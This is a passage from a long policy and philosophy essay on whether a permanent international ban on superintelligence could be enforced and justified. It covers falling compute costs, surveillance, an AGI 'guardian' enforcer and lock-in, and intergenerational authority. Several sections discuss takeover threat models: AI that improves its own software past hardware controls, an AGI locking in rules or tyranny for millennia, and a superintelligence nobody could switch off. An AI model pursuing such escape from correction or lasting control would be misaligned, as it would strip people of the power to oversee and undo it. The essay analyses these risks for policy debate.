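which is close to ln F / r when r is small. At 1 per cent a year, a tenfold fall takes about 230 years. At 0.1 per cent it takes about 2,300. To keep the total fall within a factor of ten for ten thousand years, the enforcers would have to hold progress to 0.023 per cent a year, or about a fortieth of one per cent.

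Progress under a ban would probably be uneven, so it may be easier to count discoveries. A cost decline of 1 per cent a year is equivalent to one discovery every 230 years that cuts the cost tenfold and escapes suppression, or 43 such discoveries in ten thousand years. At 0.1 per cent a year, there would be four over the same period, and the cost would fall about 22,000-fold in total. That equals the estimated efficiency gain from better language-model algorithms between 2012 and 2023.

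How much progress a ban can tolerate depends on the initial gap between the cost of superintelligence and the amount a group could spend without being detected. Suppose superintelligence would cost a trillion dollars and inspectors would notice any secret project larger than ten million, a gap of 100,000 times. If the cost fell by 1 per cent a year, the gap would close in about 1,100 years. At 0.1 per cent, it would last about 11,500 years, long enough for the yardstick used here. The claim that a ban must hold progress at practically zero is therefore a little too strong, though the tolerable rate is still far below anything industrial societies have known. If a ban started only after the cost had fallen enough to leave a tenfold gap, that gap would close in a fifth of the time at the same rate of progress.

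Economic growth also makes AI more affordable. If incomes grow by 1 per cent a year while the cost of building AI stays fixed, a rogue group will eventually be able to afford it, just as it would if incomes stayed fixed and the cost fell. The inspectors' budget would grow too, but the extra money only helps if they use it to find the hidden projects that such groups can now fund. Anyone who supports a permanent ban and also hopes for ten thousand years of economic growth has to explain how detection would keep pace.

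### Do physical limits help?

Computing costs cannot fall forever. If they fell by 1 per cent a year for ten thousand years, they would shrink by a factor of more than 10^43, which is physically impossible. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. If computing costs reach a minimum, inspectors can plan for that level.

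Unfortunately for enforcers, the physical minimum energy for computation is very low. A leading AI chip of 2022, running at full speed, would use about 200,000 kilowatt-hours to perform 10^24 operations, roughly as much as twenty American homes use in a year. If each operation erases a thousand bits, Landauer's limit for the same work is less than one kilowatt-hour. Designs that avoid erasing bits might in principle use even less. Engineers may never get near Landauer's limit, but they know that computing can be much more efficient than on today's chips because brains exist. A brain runs on 12 to 20 watts, so it uses 3,000 to 5,000 kilowatt-hours over thirty years, which a household could buy for under $1,000.

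The brain shows only what is enough for human-level intelligence, and the minimum for superintelligence is unknown. If superintelligence needed 10^35 operations whatever the method, a single training run would use about as much electricity as Belgium does in a year, even at the same limit, and satellites could probably find it. Physical limits would then greatly help enforce the ban. They would help very little if superintelligence mainly requires running many fast copies of something like a good human mind. Nobody can settle which is right without doing some of the research that the ban would forbid.

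### Banning chips and research while AI is still expensive

Supporters of a ban mostly accept that costs are falling but, contrary to Barnett, conclude that governments should act before costs fall further. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, points out that an inspector would need to watch only a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and most of the designs come from Nvidia. Analysts have tracked the construction of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates using freely available satellite images. But Miotti warns that within a few years the resources needed could become too small to monitor.

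In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the charge of totalitarianism. They argue that a ban adopted now would intrude on ordinary life no more than nuclear weapons controls do, because a cutting-edge system still needs so many specialized chips. They concede that in ten years people may be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop if chips and algorithms are allowed to keep improving, so they propose forbidding those improvements too.

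*Why a research ban?* argues that enforcement would require banning research as well as hardware. A single 2017 paper, which introduced the Transformer, started the rise of today's language models, and another like it could put powerful AI within reach of consumer machines. Enforcement would then become "onerous" and would fail sooner. *Why a research ban?* accepts that no law can stop scientists from thinking, but estimates that making it illegal to publish new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people and nearly all companies, leaving the rest to the police and intelligence services.

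Deterrence is a reasonable plan over a few decades. Suppose that 100,000 people in each generation could make useful advances in AI. Deterring 99.9 per cent of them would leave 100, who would have to work without university posts or large computers while evading investigators. Over 400 generations, however, that adds up to 40,000 people, and "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, had only eight authors. It is unclear how many discoveries 40,000 people would make under these conditions. The work of Gundlach and colleagues offers some reassurance, since people confined to small computers could not confirm which ideas work at scale. But even on small computers the Transformer had roughly an eightfold advantage over the LSTM, which a competent researcher would be unlikely to overlook.

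Scientific research that remained legal would also make AI cheaper to build. Neuroscientists study how brains learn, and mathematicians and statisticians study learning in general, for reasons unrelated to building AI. Manufacturers would still want better chips for phones and medical scanners. If a research ban exempted all this work, it would allow discoveries that lower the cost of AI. To prevent those discoveries, the ban would have to cover a good part of modern science.

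Yudkowsky and Soares do not need to solve this problem, because their ban is meant to end. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* they say that eighty years "might well be enough". To keep the cost from falling more than tenfold in eighty years, enforcers would have to limit the decline to 2.8 per cent a year. For a ban of ten thousand years, the limit would be less than a hundredth of that. Their claim that a ban need not be invasive may well be right for a ban of eighty years, but it is not evidence that a permanent ban could avoid being invasive.

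They also answer Barnett's point about incentives. A government that understood superintelligence as certain death would no more build it than start a nuclear war, they say, and if a government failed to understand this, others could stop it by force, as the United States tried to do when it bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. This argument removes the temptation only for leaders who share their estimate of the danger. They themselves worry that a leader who sees a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone might well take the gamble. If a ban succeeded, nobody would see the catastrophe it prevented, and leaders three thousand years from now would have to trust warnings from people whose machines they had never seen.

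A ban on chips alone might not even last decades if AI systems can already do AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether such systems could improve their own software in a rapid loop. It concludes that if they could, limits on hardware would become irrelevant and existing safeguards might quickly become inadequate. Epoch AI thinks the need for computation would probably slow this process, but does not rule out a rapid loop. A ban would be safer if it took effect before such systems existed. Otherwise, it would have to cover them as well as the chips.

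### How much surveillance?

The required surveillance depends on how many people could break the ban. Suppose there are n attempts a year to build superintelligence, inspectors miss a share s of them, and every attempt they miss succeeds. For the ban to have an even chance of lasting T years,

s = ln 2 / (nT).

The attempts in this table are invented, but they show how the task changes as AI becomes cheaper.

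| Who could build it | Attempts a year | Share inspectors may miss over 80 years | Share they may miss over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten governments, each trying once a century | 0.1 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 1,400 |
| A thousand organisations, each trying once in a thousand years | 1 | 1 in 115 | 1 in 14,400 |
| Eight billion people, one in a million of whom tries each year | 8,000 | 1 in 920,000 | 1 in 115 million |

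Ordinary intelligence services might manage the enforcement described in the first row, at least for eighty years. No police force has ever come close to the enforcement described in the last row, and it is hard to see how one could without monitoring what everyone does at home.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the general case for such surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He hypothesises that at some level of technology civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it has left the "semi-anarchic default condition". Under that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals or small groups from doing highly illegal things, and the world cannot reliably solve its worst coordination problems. He thinks making a vulnerable world safe would take far more preventive policing and far stronger global governance than exist now. One of his illustrations is a "freedom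 tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear and that software would monitor for signs of forbidden work.

Bostrom does not recommend the collar. He presents surveillance and global governance as protection worth having to the extent that the vulnerable world hypothesis is likely to be true, and he also discusses their dangers. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay that attacks his proposal, concedes in its discussion that Bostrom is giving one reason in favour, not a final verdict. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. His doubt has some force for technology in general. For AI, several groups have measured the fall in cost, though a sceptic can still dispute whether cheap AI would be so destructive.

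In a post for Econlib (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan warns that people who turn to world government to deal with global catastrophic risks could easily create a totalitarian one. He estimates a 5 per cent chance that such a government will arise within a thousand years and last for a thousand more. In an earlier Econlib post (2005), he explains that totalitarian states have so far been short-lived because of succession problems. A regime lasts only if its next leaders still believe in it, but while freer countries exist, it has to expose those future leaders to outside ideas or fall behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it would not face this choice. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that its subjects would have nowhere to emigrate to.

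An ideal enforcer of a permanent ban would have worldwide reach, detailed knowledge of what people are doing, and no competitor that could profit by defecting. Caplan expects tyranny to become stable under those same conditions. The ban's purpose is to prevent faster rivals from ever appearing, but that would also remove one of the pressures that have brought down tyrannies.

It doesn't follow that a ban makes tyranny likely. Caplan calls his 5 per cent a guess, and *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes the path to a lasting regime as a series of unlikely steps, starting with dominance over much of the world. Most governments would also find total surveillance repugnant, and as AI became cheaper they might let the ban lapse rather than create a police state. The objection is therefore strongest against the later centuries of a permanent ban.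 If AI becomes cheap enough to build at home, governments will have to monitor homes or the ban will fail. This problem hardly arises in the first few decades, provided that the ban also stops AI from getting cheaper to build.

A supporter of the ban could accept a police state as the lesser evil. If superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, even a bad government is better, since later generations might overthrow it. The trade looks much worse if the probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent and falling. A police state would also defeat the purpose for anyone who wanted the ban to protect human freedom.

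### Could AI enforce the ban?

No human organisation has come close to the reliability required in the last row of the table. An AI system might, and in 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed one called the "AI Nanny". It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control over a large force of robots. It would prevent dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI, while humanity worked out what it wanted. Goertzel gave it strong inhibitions against changing its own goals and against doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose. It would also have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, so he was proposing a long pause rather than a permanent ban.

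*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives a reason to think that such a system could hold a rule in place for much longer. It argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals, and institutions that pursue them, for millions of years and perhaps far longer. Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors want different things, but an institution run by AGI need not have successors. Its operators could store its goals digitally, keep many copies in different places, and use error correction to repair any that became corrupted. If a new situation made the rule ambiguous, they could restart an original copy of the system and ask it what the rule meant. Once such an institution was dominant, no rival would be strong enough to remove it.

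The rate at which past empires collapsed would then be a poor guide, because such an institution might last far longer than any in the historical record. But the argument assumes that somebody can build AGI that faithfully pursues the goals it is given, and it shows only that lock-in would be feasible. Whoever controlled the system could also use it to lock in a tyranny, and it would solve the succession problem that Caplan hopes would keep a tyranny from lasting.

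If only AGI could keep AI banned for ten thousand years, a ban on all AGI without exception could not last that long, because it would forbid its only adequate enforcer. The bill from Sanders and Casar would have this problem, since its ban begins at the human level, and so would Stop AI's proposal. A ban that starts well above the human level could avoid the problem in principle. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument does not require superintelligence, so the law could permit an AGI enforcer and forbid anything stronger. A ban could also make the enforcer its only exception. Either version is logically coherent as a permanent ban on superintelligence, but neither would permanently stop transformative AI, because an AI that governed research worldwide would itself have changed the world at least as much as farming did.

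An exception for a guardian AI is hard to justify for people who support the ban because they think AI is uncontrollable. They would have to believe that engineers can build a highly capable AI that will follow its instructions for thousands of years with nobody able to correct it. Showing that this is possible would remove a large part of the case for the ban, though not all of it, since control over a human-level system doesn't guarantee control over one that far exceeds its makers. The exception is even harder to justify for supporters who want to keep machines from making decisions so that human thought remains foremost, because they would be handing the most important decision to a machine.

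They might do better with narrow tools, each built for one task. Some could look for unexplained power use or the construction of chip factories, and others could check that chips run only approved programs. None of these jobs seems to require general intelligence, and they suit a world in which building AI is still expensive. The tools could even help in the last row of the table. If software scanned eight billion people every day and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would produce 8,000 false alarms a day, which the world's police forces could investigate between them. Attempts that raise no alarm are harder to deal with. People who want to evade a tool will learn what it looks for, so a human institution with an ordinary lifespan again has to keep improving it.

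Improving the enforcement tools would also require staff who understand forbidden AI well enough to recognise new forms of it. Nuclear inspectorates need physicists for the same reason, but a physicist cannot build a bomb without fissile material. An AI inspectorate's laboratory would have both the experts and a legal supply of chips, so as AI became cheaper to build, the laboratory would become one of the most likely places for someone to break the ban.

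## Can people alive now justify a rule for the distant future?

Even if a ban could last and cost little to enforce, people in the year 9000 could object that people in the 2020s knew too little about life in 9000 to decide for them. They could also object that no generation has the right to make rules for people it will never meet.

The argument from knowledge runs as follows:

1. People can justify a rule for a given time only if they have good evidence that it will do more good than harm at that time.
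2. Whether a ban on superintelligence does more good than harm in the year 9000 depends on how dangerous it would be to build superintelligence then, what other dangers people face, and what they want.
3. Nobody alive now has good evidence about any of these things.
4. So nobody alive now can justify a ban for the year 9000, or a permanent ban, which includes that year.

The argument from authority doesn't depend on how much anyone knows:

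1. A rule has legitimate authority over people only if they have some say in it.
2. A permanent ban applies to people who will live thousands of years after its authors die.
3. Those people can have no say in whether to adopt it.
4. So a permanent ban has no legitimate authority over them.

Someone can accept both arguments and still support a ban for the next twenty years. Writers on AI seldom explain either argument, and most of the material comes from older debates about charity, public debt and constitutions. On the Effective Altruism Forum, H.F. imagined a world in which nobody develops AGI, or governments ban it, and humans remain the dominant intelligent species for more than 10,000 years. In January 2024 H.F. added that permanently stalling technological progress no longer seemed a realistic option. H.F. was doubting that a ban could last, which is compatible with believing that a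 lasting ban would be justified.

### Cluelessness

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman describes a bandit in what is now southern Germany who, around 100 BC, spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Almost any act can have consequences on this scale, because it changes who meets whom and when, and therefore which children are born. Lenman concludes that the effects people can foresee are a tiny part of the total and give almost no clue to whether an act does good overall.

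Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), thinks our ignorance of long-run effects is harmless in ordinary cases. If you help someone across the road, you might set off a chain of events that ends in a war, but you might just as easily prevent one. You have no reason to expect either, so the two possibilities cancel out. She is more worried by cases with real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them, which she calls complex cluelessness. Saving children from malaria, for instance, also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this makes things better and that it makes them worse.

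A permanent ban on AI is a case of complex cluelessness. It might ensure that our distant descendants exist and run their own affairs. But it might also deny them cures or a defence against some other catastrophe, or leave them under a government that inspects everything they do. These possibilities don't cancel out, because each has specific reasons behind it and nobody knows how large the effects would be.

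But if nobody can tell whether a permanent ban would be better or worse for people in the year 9000, that cluelessness counts against allowing development as much as against banning it. The argument from knowledge seems to favour freedom to build only because its first premise requires evidence from people who make rules but not from people who do irreversible things without them. If both need evidence, effects on the far future can't settle the choice, and people have to decide on evidence about the next few decades or centuries. That evidence might well justify a ban now, but not a promise never to lift it.

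The third premise is also too sweeping, because some predictions are safe over enormous spans. If someone buries an object that doesn't corrode deep underground, it will probably still be there in a million years. Other long-range forecasts are less reliable, and Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* collects reasons for pessimism about them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political predictions fell towards chance within about five years, although Tarsney points out that it stayed significantly above chance. There is no good collection of forecasts that look more than a century ahead.

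If humanity dies out, it will almost certainly stay extinct. Evidence that superintelligence would kill everyone this century is therefore also evidence that building it would leave no humans alive in the year 9000. A supporter of a ban can use this evidence without knowing anything about the politics or machines of that time. But it supports only a ban on building superintelligence with this century's methods.

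### How effects fade

Tarsney's main subject is longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mostly on how their actions affect the very distant future. The epistemic challenge to longtermism is that even if some available actions would greatly improve that future, nobody can tell which ones. He concentrates on one reason for this, that later events may cancel whatever difference an action makes.

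He compares two ways to give away $1 million. Spent on public health in poor countries, he assumes, the money buys 10,000 years of healthy life. Spent on preventing human extinction, it raises by a tiny amount, p, the probability that a civilisation exists a thousand years from now, the point from which he measures time. After that, two kinds of event can cancel the difference. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the gift helped to save. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved or arrived from elsewhere, so that a civilisation would have existed anyway. If such events occur at a constant rate r per year, the chance that the difference is still there after t years is

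exp(−rt).

If humanity stays on Earth and civilisation is worth v each year, the expected benefit is the sum of pv × exp(−rt) over all the years that the planet remains habitable. Unless r is extremely small, that comes to about

pv / r.

Tarsney deliberately picks a low p, 2 in 10^14, and sets v at 6 billion years of healthy life per year. The gift then produces an expected 0.00012 years of healthy life annually, and would need about 83 million years to match the 10,000 years of healthy life from public health. So r must be below about 1.2 in 100 million a year, which would be hard for a species confined to one planet to achieve. With p at 1 in 10^10 and a civilisation worth a hundred times as much, the gift needs only about 170 years, and r can be as high as 0.6 per cent. If humanity settles other star systems, the stakes grow with the volume of space it occupies, and even with the low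 p the gift does better than public health as long as r is below about 1.35 in 10,000.

Nobody knows r, so Tarsney also averages over its possible values. A small chance that r is very low is then enough to make a gift towards preventing extinction the better one. He is uneasy about this because the result may depend on a combination of assumptions with a probability of 1 in 10^18 or less. People who put the danger from AI at 10 or 50 per cent aren't relying on odds that small when they call for a ban now, but someone who values a ban for its effects in the year 9000 may be relying on them if the ban is no more durable than an ancient empire.

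The right value of r for an AI ban depends on what the ban changes. If it saves humanity from extinction, few later events could cancel the benefit, except another fatal catastrophe. If it only keeps superintelligence from existing in a given year, its effect could be cancelled by any lapse, or by a later generation that would have adopted its own ban anyway. Tarsney suspects that r is generally higher for reforms of institutions and values than for preventing extinction, because later people can more easily undo such reforms or make them for themselves. If r is based on the 220-year mean life of Arbesman's empires, it is about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a ban that did equal good in every year of its existence would do 99 per cent of its expected good within about a thousand years.

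This weakens the argument from knowledge, though supporters of a permanent ban may not welcome the reason. If a ban will almost certainly be gone by the year 9000, the people who enact it hardly need to justify it for that year. The argument is strongest against a ban that would last, such as one enforced by an AGI guardian. The better people's reasons for promising that a ban will be permanent, the more evidence they need about the distant future.

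### Jefferson's nineteen years

The classic statement of the argument from authority is Jefferson's letter of 6 September 1789, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*. Jefferson asks whether one generation has a right to bind another and answers that it doesn't. He starts from a principle he calls self-evident, "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is a legal right to use a property and take what it produces without using it up. Jefferson thinks a generation is like a tenant for life, who can eat the apples from an orchard but can't leave the next tenant a debt secured on it.

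To find out how long a generation lasts, Jefferson first imagines that everyone is born on the same day, comes of age at 21 and dies 34 years later. These people could bind themselves for 34 years at age 21, but for only one year at 54. In reality people are born and die every day, so he looks for the date by which most of the adults who made a decision will have died. He uses the French naturalist Buffon's table of ages at death and supposes a society with 23,994 births a year. It would have 617,703 members, 348,417 of them over 21, and half of those adults would die within 18 years and 8 months. He rounds this to 19 years, which happens to be the life expectancy that Elkins and colleagues later found for national constitutions. In a rich country today, the same method would give over thirty years.

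Jefferson's first concern is public debt, but he extends the principle to all legislation. He writes that no society can make a perpetual constitution "or even a perpetual law", and that enforcing a law for more than 19 years "is an act of force, and not of right". After ten thousand years, a permanent ban on AI would have lasted about 526 times as long as he allows.

Later generations could repeal the ban, but Jefferson argues that a power of repeal is not as good as an expiry date because majorities can't always get their way. He says that representation is unequal, factions capture public bodies, and bribery and private interests corrupt their decisions. His point applies even more strongly to treaties. Under the unanimity rule in Yudkowsky and Soares's draft, a single government could keep a ban that the rest of humanity wanted to end.

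In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in February 1790 that the living inherit the improvements the dead made to the earth, and in fairness inherit obligations too. A generation may borrow to repel an invader whose conquest would have hurt its descendants for centuries, and 19 years may be too short to repay the loan. Madison's test is whether the obligations the dead leave to the living exceed the benefits they leave them.

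By that test, an AI ban could bind later generations for a while. If superintelligence would have killed everyone, those generations would owe their existence to the ban, and some restriction on research would be a small burden in return. The ban would be harder to justify once people could build superintelligence safely. They would still owe their existence to it, but they would be living under restrictions for protection they no longer needed.

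Madison also thinks that laws with an expiry date would be dangerous in practice. As each date approached, people would fight over what came next, and if they failed to agree, there might be an interval with no government. He argues instead that people tacitly assent to a law when they leave it in place without objecting. Without tacit assent, he argues, even majority rule would bind only those who had personally agreed to it. Tacit assent is a reasonable basis for a ban that people could easily end, but silence is much weaker evidence of assent if ending the ban required every government's consent, or if people faced prison for the research they would need to make a case against it.

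### Can the dead rule anyone?

Some philosophers doubt that the dead can bind the living. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman holds that "Only the future can enforce the law on the future", and that later people who leave a law alone presumably want to keep it. Gosseries (2021), in *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*, largely agrees, concluding that we bequeath rules to later people but don't rule them. He compares generations with countries. A state can forbid its citizens to do something abroad because it can arrest them when they come home or seize the property they left behind. A dead generation can do neither. If Armenia passed a law today that required special ceremonies in 2115 and 2215, Armenians could abolish the duty in 2114 and no one from our time could stop them.

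If so, an ordinary AI ban doesn't subject anyone in the distant future to the will of the people who wrote it. A government that wanted to leave the ban in the year 3000 might face sanctions or bombs, but they would come from other governments of that time, acting for their own reasons. Gosseries makes much the same point about inherited foreign debts, which a living creditor enforces.

But the dead can also act through the living. An executor carries out the wishes of somebody who can no longer dismiss them, and a judge who tries to follow the intentions of a constitution's authors does something similar. For ordinary laws this influence weakens with time, since each generation of judges reads the text in its own way. An AGI guardian would be more troubling, because its founders could in effect use it to police people thousands of years after their own deaths, and Gosseries's reassurance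 would no longer apply.

He allows that one generation can enforce a rule on later ones by depriving them of the means to break it, and gives opposition to research on some forms of AI as an example. Destroying chip factories would have this effect only until people rebuilt them.

### Do the arguments prove too much?

Applied strictly, both arguments imply that many decisions most people approve of are unjustified. The framers of the United States Constitution knew nothing about life in the present century, and nobody alive today had a say in their work. A government that protects a forest forever can't know whether people in the year 9000 will care about forests.

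Constitutions and forests, however, can do enough good in their first century to be justified by that alone, and later people can amend a constitution or cut down a forest. The difficulty of doing so matters because, as *Constitutions and Future Generations* points out, whatever makes a constitution better at protecting future people's rights also reduces their freedom to adopt their own rules. The political scientist Jörg Tremmel divides the worry about long-lasting constitutions into a loss of sovereignty and a loss of welfare. A permanent ban on AI could cause both. It would be harder to undo than a nature reserve, and it would keep later people from the benefits of a technology that might by then be safe.

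Even a strict reading of the argument from knowledge allows some permanent rules. We can defend a permanent law against slavery without forecasting the year 9000, because the reasons for it don't depend on what machines exist then. Stop AI's ideal of human pre-eminence is a principle of the same general kind, so ignorance of the future doesn't refute it. But the argument from authority does apply to it. Slaves in any century would have reason to welcome the law against slavery, whereas people in the year 9000 might reasonably reject Stop AI's ideal and resent having to live by it. Others might not want to live alongside superintelligence and would be glad of the ban.

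### Which choice binds descendants more?

The objection that people alive now have no authority to decide for future generations also counts against building superintelligence. A government can repeal a ban, but people might be unable to switch off a superintelligence after its first few years, and nobody could undo an extinction it caused. Anyone who raises the objection therefore has to apply it to both choices, and more strongly to whichever is harder to reverse.

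Gosseries makes the general point when he criticises theories that give a say in a law only to the people subject to it. He asks why democratic legitimacy should matter when we regulate the colour of future ice creams but not when we decide whether humankind will exist. Destroying an island keeps people off it more surely than prohibiting entry does. He also discusses a 2021 order of the German Constitutional Court on the country's climate law. The court found that the emissions permitted until 2030 would require later cuts so severe that the cuts threatened practically every freedom the constitution protects. On that reasoning, a permissive law can restrict later people's liberty as much as a prohibition can.

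Gosseries (2016), in *Generational Sovereignty*, distinguishes a generation's jurisdictional sovereignty, roughly its authority to make its own rules, from its effective sovereignty, roughly its power to achieve what it decides. A permanent ban takes away a little of later generations' authority but leaves them most of their power. An uncontrollable superintelligence could take away their power to carry out their decisions, even if their parliaments were still free to pass any law.

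The comparison is less one-sided if the superintelligence is friendly. It might give later people more real choices than they would have under any ban, including the choice to live without it. Jefferson would presumably still object to a benevolent ruler that nobody could remove. But someone who cares about what people can actually do with their lives might reasonably prefer that ruler to a ban. The comparison therefore depends a lot on how likely a friendly superintelligence is.

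A ban can also be harder to reverse than it looks. People who grow up with a strong taboo against superintelligence may never seriously consider lifting it. Officials who enforce the ban will have careers to protect and, in the worst case, the powers of a police state. Some losses would be permanent even if the ban were lifted, such as the deaths of people from diseases that superintelligence might have cured. A ban is still more reversible than extinction, but the difference is smaller than it would be if ending the ban only required repealing a law.

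Philosophers also disagree about who holds sovereignty. Gosseries argues in *Sovereignty across living generations* that it passes from each living generation to the next. The opposing view is that it belongs to a people across all its generations. On that view, no generation may decide alone to impose a permanent ban or to create superintelligence. People alive now can't avoid deciding, but they can choose the option that leaves the most for later people to decide.

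### What is it worth to keep the choice open?

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. Development is irreversible, but a government that preserves the land can still develop it later, when people know more about what it is worth. They showed that preservation therefore has an extra value, now often called option value, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

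Suppose that a safe superintelligence would be worth 100 units and a disastrous one would cost 200, compared with having none. People today think it has a 70 per cent chance of being safe. The expected value of building it now is

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10,

so building looks better than a permanent ban, which is worth 0. Now suppose that people could wait one generation and find out for certain whether it is safe. The delay reduces the value of a safe system from 100 to 80. They would build it only if it was safe, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 80, or 56.

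| Choice today | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build now | 10 |
| Ban that nobody can ever lift | 0 |
| Ban for a generation, then decide with full knowledge | 56 |
| Ban for a generation, then decide with no new knowledge | 0 |

Option value thus supports a ban now but opposes making it irrevocable, because an irrevocable ban, like building, removes the option to decide later. That option has value only if people learn something in the meantime. If the next generation knows no more than this one, building would have an expected value of −4 by then, so that generation would decline to build and gain nothing from the delay. A ban that stopped nearly all AI research, including safety research, could end up in the bottom row of the table.

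People who are very pessimistic about superintelligence can use the same calculation to argue for an unbreakable ban, because later people might lift a ban by mistake. Suppose later people recognise every safe system but also approve a share w of the dangerous ones. For someone who thinks superintelligence is 70 per cent likely to be safe, the option to lift the ban then has a value of 56 − 60w, so it is worth having unless later people would approve more than 93 per cent of dangerous systems. For someone who thinks safety is only 10 per cent likely, the value is 8 − 180w, and the option is worse than an unbreakable ban if they would approve more than about 4 per cent. If the loss from disaster were 10,000 units instead of 200, even the person who thinks safety is 70 per cent likely should want an unbreakable ban once w exceeds about 2 per cent.

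This is probably the best case for restricting later generations. Its advocates need only believe that superintelligence is very dangerous and that people will always be too likely to misjudge it. They don't need to know what life will be like in the year 9000. But the belief about misjudgement is a prediction about every later century, and there is little evidence for it beyond the mistakes of this one.

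### What if each generation decides again?

A ban could instead run for a fixed term, after which the people then alive would decide whether to renew it. A 19-year term would satisfy Jefferson's principle. The argument from knowledge would also be much weaker, since at each renewal people would need evidence about the dangers of the next 19 years rather than those of the year 9000.

A ban that must be renewed cannot promise to be permanent. Ten thousand years contain about 526 terms of 19 years, and the ban ends the first time a vote fails. If each vote had a 99 per cent chance of passing, the ban would have about a 1 in 200 chance of surviving them all. For an even chance, each vote would need a 99.87 per cent chance of passing. Some failures would be welcome, because people might decline to renew the ban after finding a safe way to build superintelligence. Others would result from impatience,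 war or a bad argument, and supporters of renewal have to accept that risk.

Repeated renewal could also produce a permanent ban that nobody ever chose. Whoever first allows superintelligence bears the danger, while most of the benefits may go to people not yet born, so each generation has a reason to leave the risk to the next. Each of the 526 decisions to wait might be sensible, but together they could lead to a future without superintelligence, which would be a serious loss if a safe system had been possible for most of that time. Yudkowsky and Soares instead predict, on the If Anyone Builds It website, that humanity will sooner or later either go extinct or make its way into a world with smarter beings. If that is right, the votes would mainly determine when and how the change comes.

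Renewal also doesn't give every generation an equal say. Every generation has to vote for the ban to keep superintelligence from ever existing, but a single generation can create it and so decide for everyone who comes after. That generation might also have selfish motives. Adults who expect to die within thirty years could gain a great deal from a superintelligence that cures ageing, while most of the people who would lose their lives or freedom if it went wrong would have no vote. A generation that respects its descendants' right to decide would therefore need stronger evidence to end the ban than to renew it.

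## How long would humanity survive without superintelligence?

A generation that renews the ban avoids the dangers of superintelligence but still faces nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and asteroids. If one of these killed everyone in the year 4000, humanity would have survived about two thousand more years under a ban meant to protect its long future. Supporters of a ban who want such a future therefore need some idea of how dangerous the world would be without superintelligence, and whether people could make it safer by other means.

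### State risk and transition risk

State risk is danger that accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition, while transition risk is danger that people face once, in moving from one condition to another. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. An asteroid strike is a state risk, because an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Building superintelligence is mainly a transition risk, because taking longer over the step doesn't generally add to the danger.

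A permanent ban avoids this one transition risk and leaves humanity exposed to every other state risk. If those risks add up to s per century, the chance that one of them causes an existential catastrophe within n centuries is

1 − (1 − s)^n.

Without superintelligence, a 1 per cent risk of extinction per century adds up to 63 per cent over ten thousand years. If a superintelligence would either kill everyone at once or permanently remove all other dangers, someone who thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone should prefer building it to a permanent ban, judging only by survival over that period. Someone who puts the chance at 95 per cent should prefer the ban. Both should prefer the ban if superintelligence would leave the other dangers unchanged.

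A ban would also turn the danger of superintelligence into a kind of state risk, because the ban could lapse in any century. In the earlier example, with a lapse every 220 years and a 1 per cent chance of superintelligence during each lapse, that risk is about 0.45 per cent a century. Some other dangers are transition risks too. A new weapon may be most dangerous in the years before anyone has a defence against it, and an AI ban would not stop people from inventing weapons.

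### What does the age of our species show?

The best evidence concerns natural dangers. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the time humans have survived to estimate an upper limit on the natural risk. This method covers every natural danger at once, including those nobody has thought of. It assumes that the yearly rate of extinction is constant, as Arbesman found for the fall of empires.

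"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" uses humanity's survival so far to estimate the annual probability of extinction from natural causes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual probability were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been roughly one in a million, so the true probability is almost certainly lower. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true probability is probably lower than that too. The genus *Homo* has existed for about two million years, and by the same reasoning the annual probability is probably below 1 in 870,000.

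These limits are equivalent to about 0.7, 0.11 and 0.011 per cent a century. If the natural risk were at one of these limits, humanity would have a 50, 89 or 99 per cent chance, respectively, of surviving another ten thousand years. The real risk may be much lower.

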